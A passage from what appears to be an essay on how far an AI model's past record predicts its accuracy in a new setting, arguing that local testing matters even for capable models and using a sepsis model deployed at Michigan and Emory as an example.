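|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 10 cases | 58% | 50% |
| 100 cases | 79% | 54% |

With 1,000 new cases, opinions about the old record hardly matter. The first objection is right about tasks such as reading X-rays, where hospitals have thousands of old cases with known outcomes. But someone still has to decide which cases count as new ones of the same kind. Michigan's patients would have been a poor guide to the right alert threshold at Emory, although both health systems used the same sepsis model for the same purpose. Research on human experts suggests which differences to look for, such as a change in base rates or familiar signs that mean something else in a different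 group of patients. This research is also useful before anyone has run a test.

People who rely on general ability in effect assume that m is large. They can point to strong correlations between benchmarks and to models that improved at coding after training on mathematics. Those correlations help rank systems, but they don't show how hard a new field is. Reasoning also can't supply missing facts. A cardiologist may reason perfectly from the wrong clinic's base rate and still misjudge a patient's risk, and a model may make the same mistake. If general ability is enough, a small local test will show that, so the argument justifies expecting good results but not skipping the test.

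The ten-year forecast has no new cases, so the estimate depends entirely on the old record, and the value of m can't come from the field itself. Researchers could estimate m from fields where outcomes arrive sooner, by checking how closely earlier models' accuracy matched what people had expected from those models' old records.
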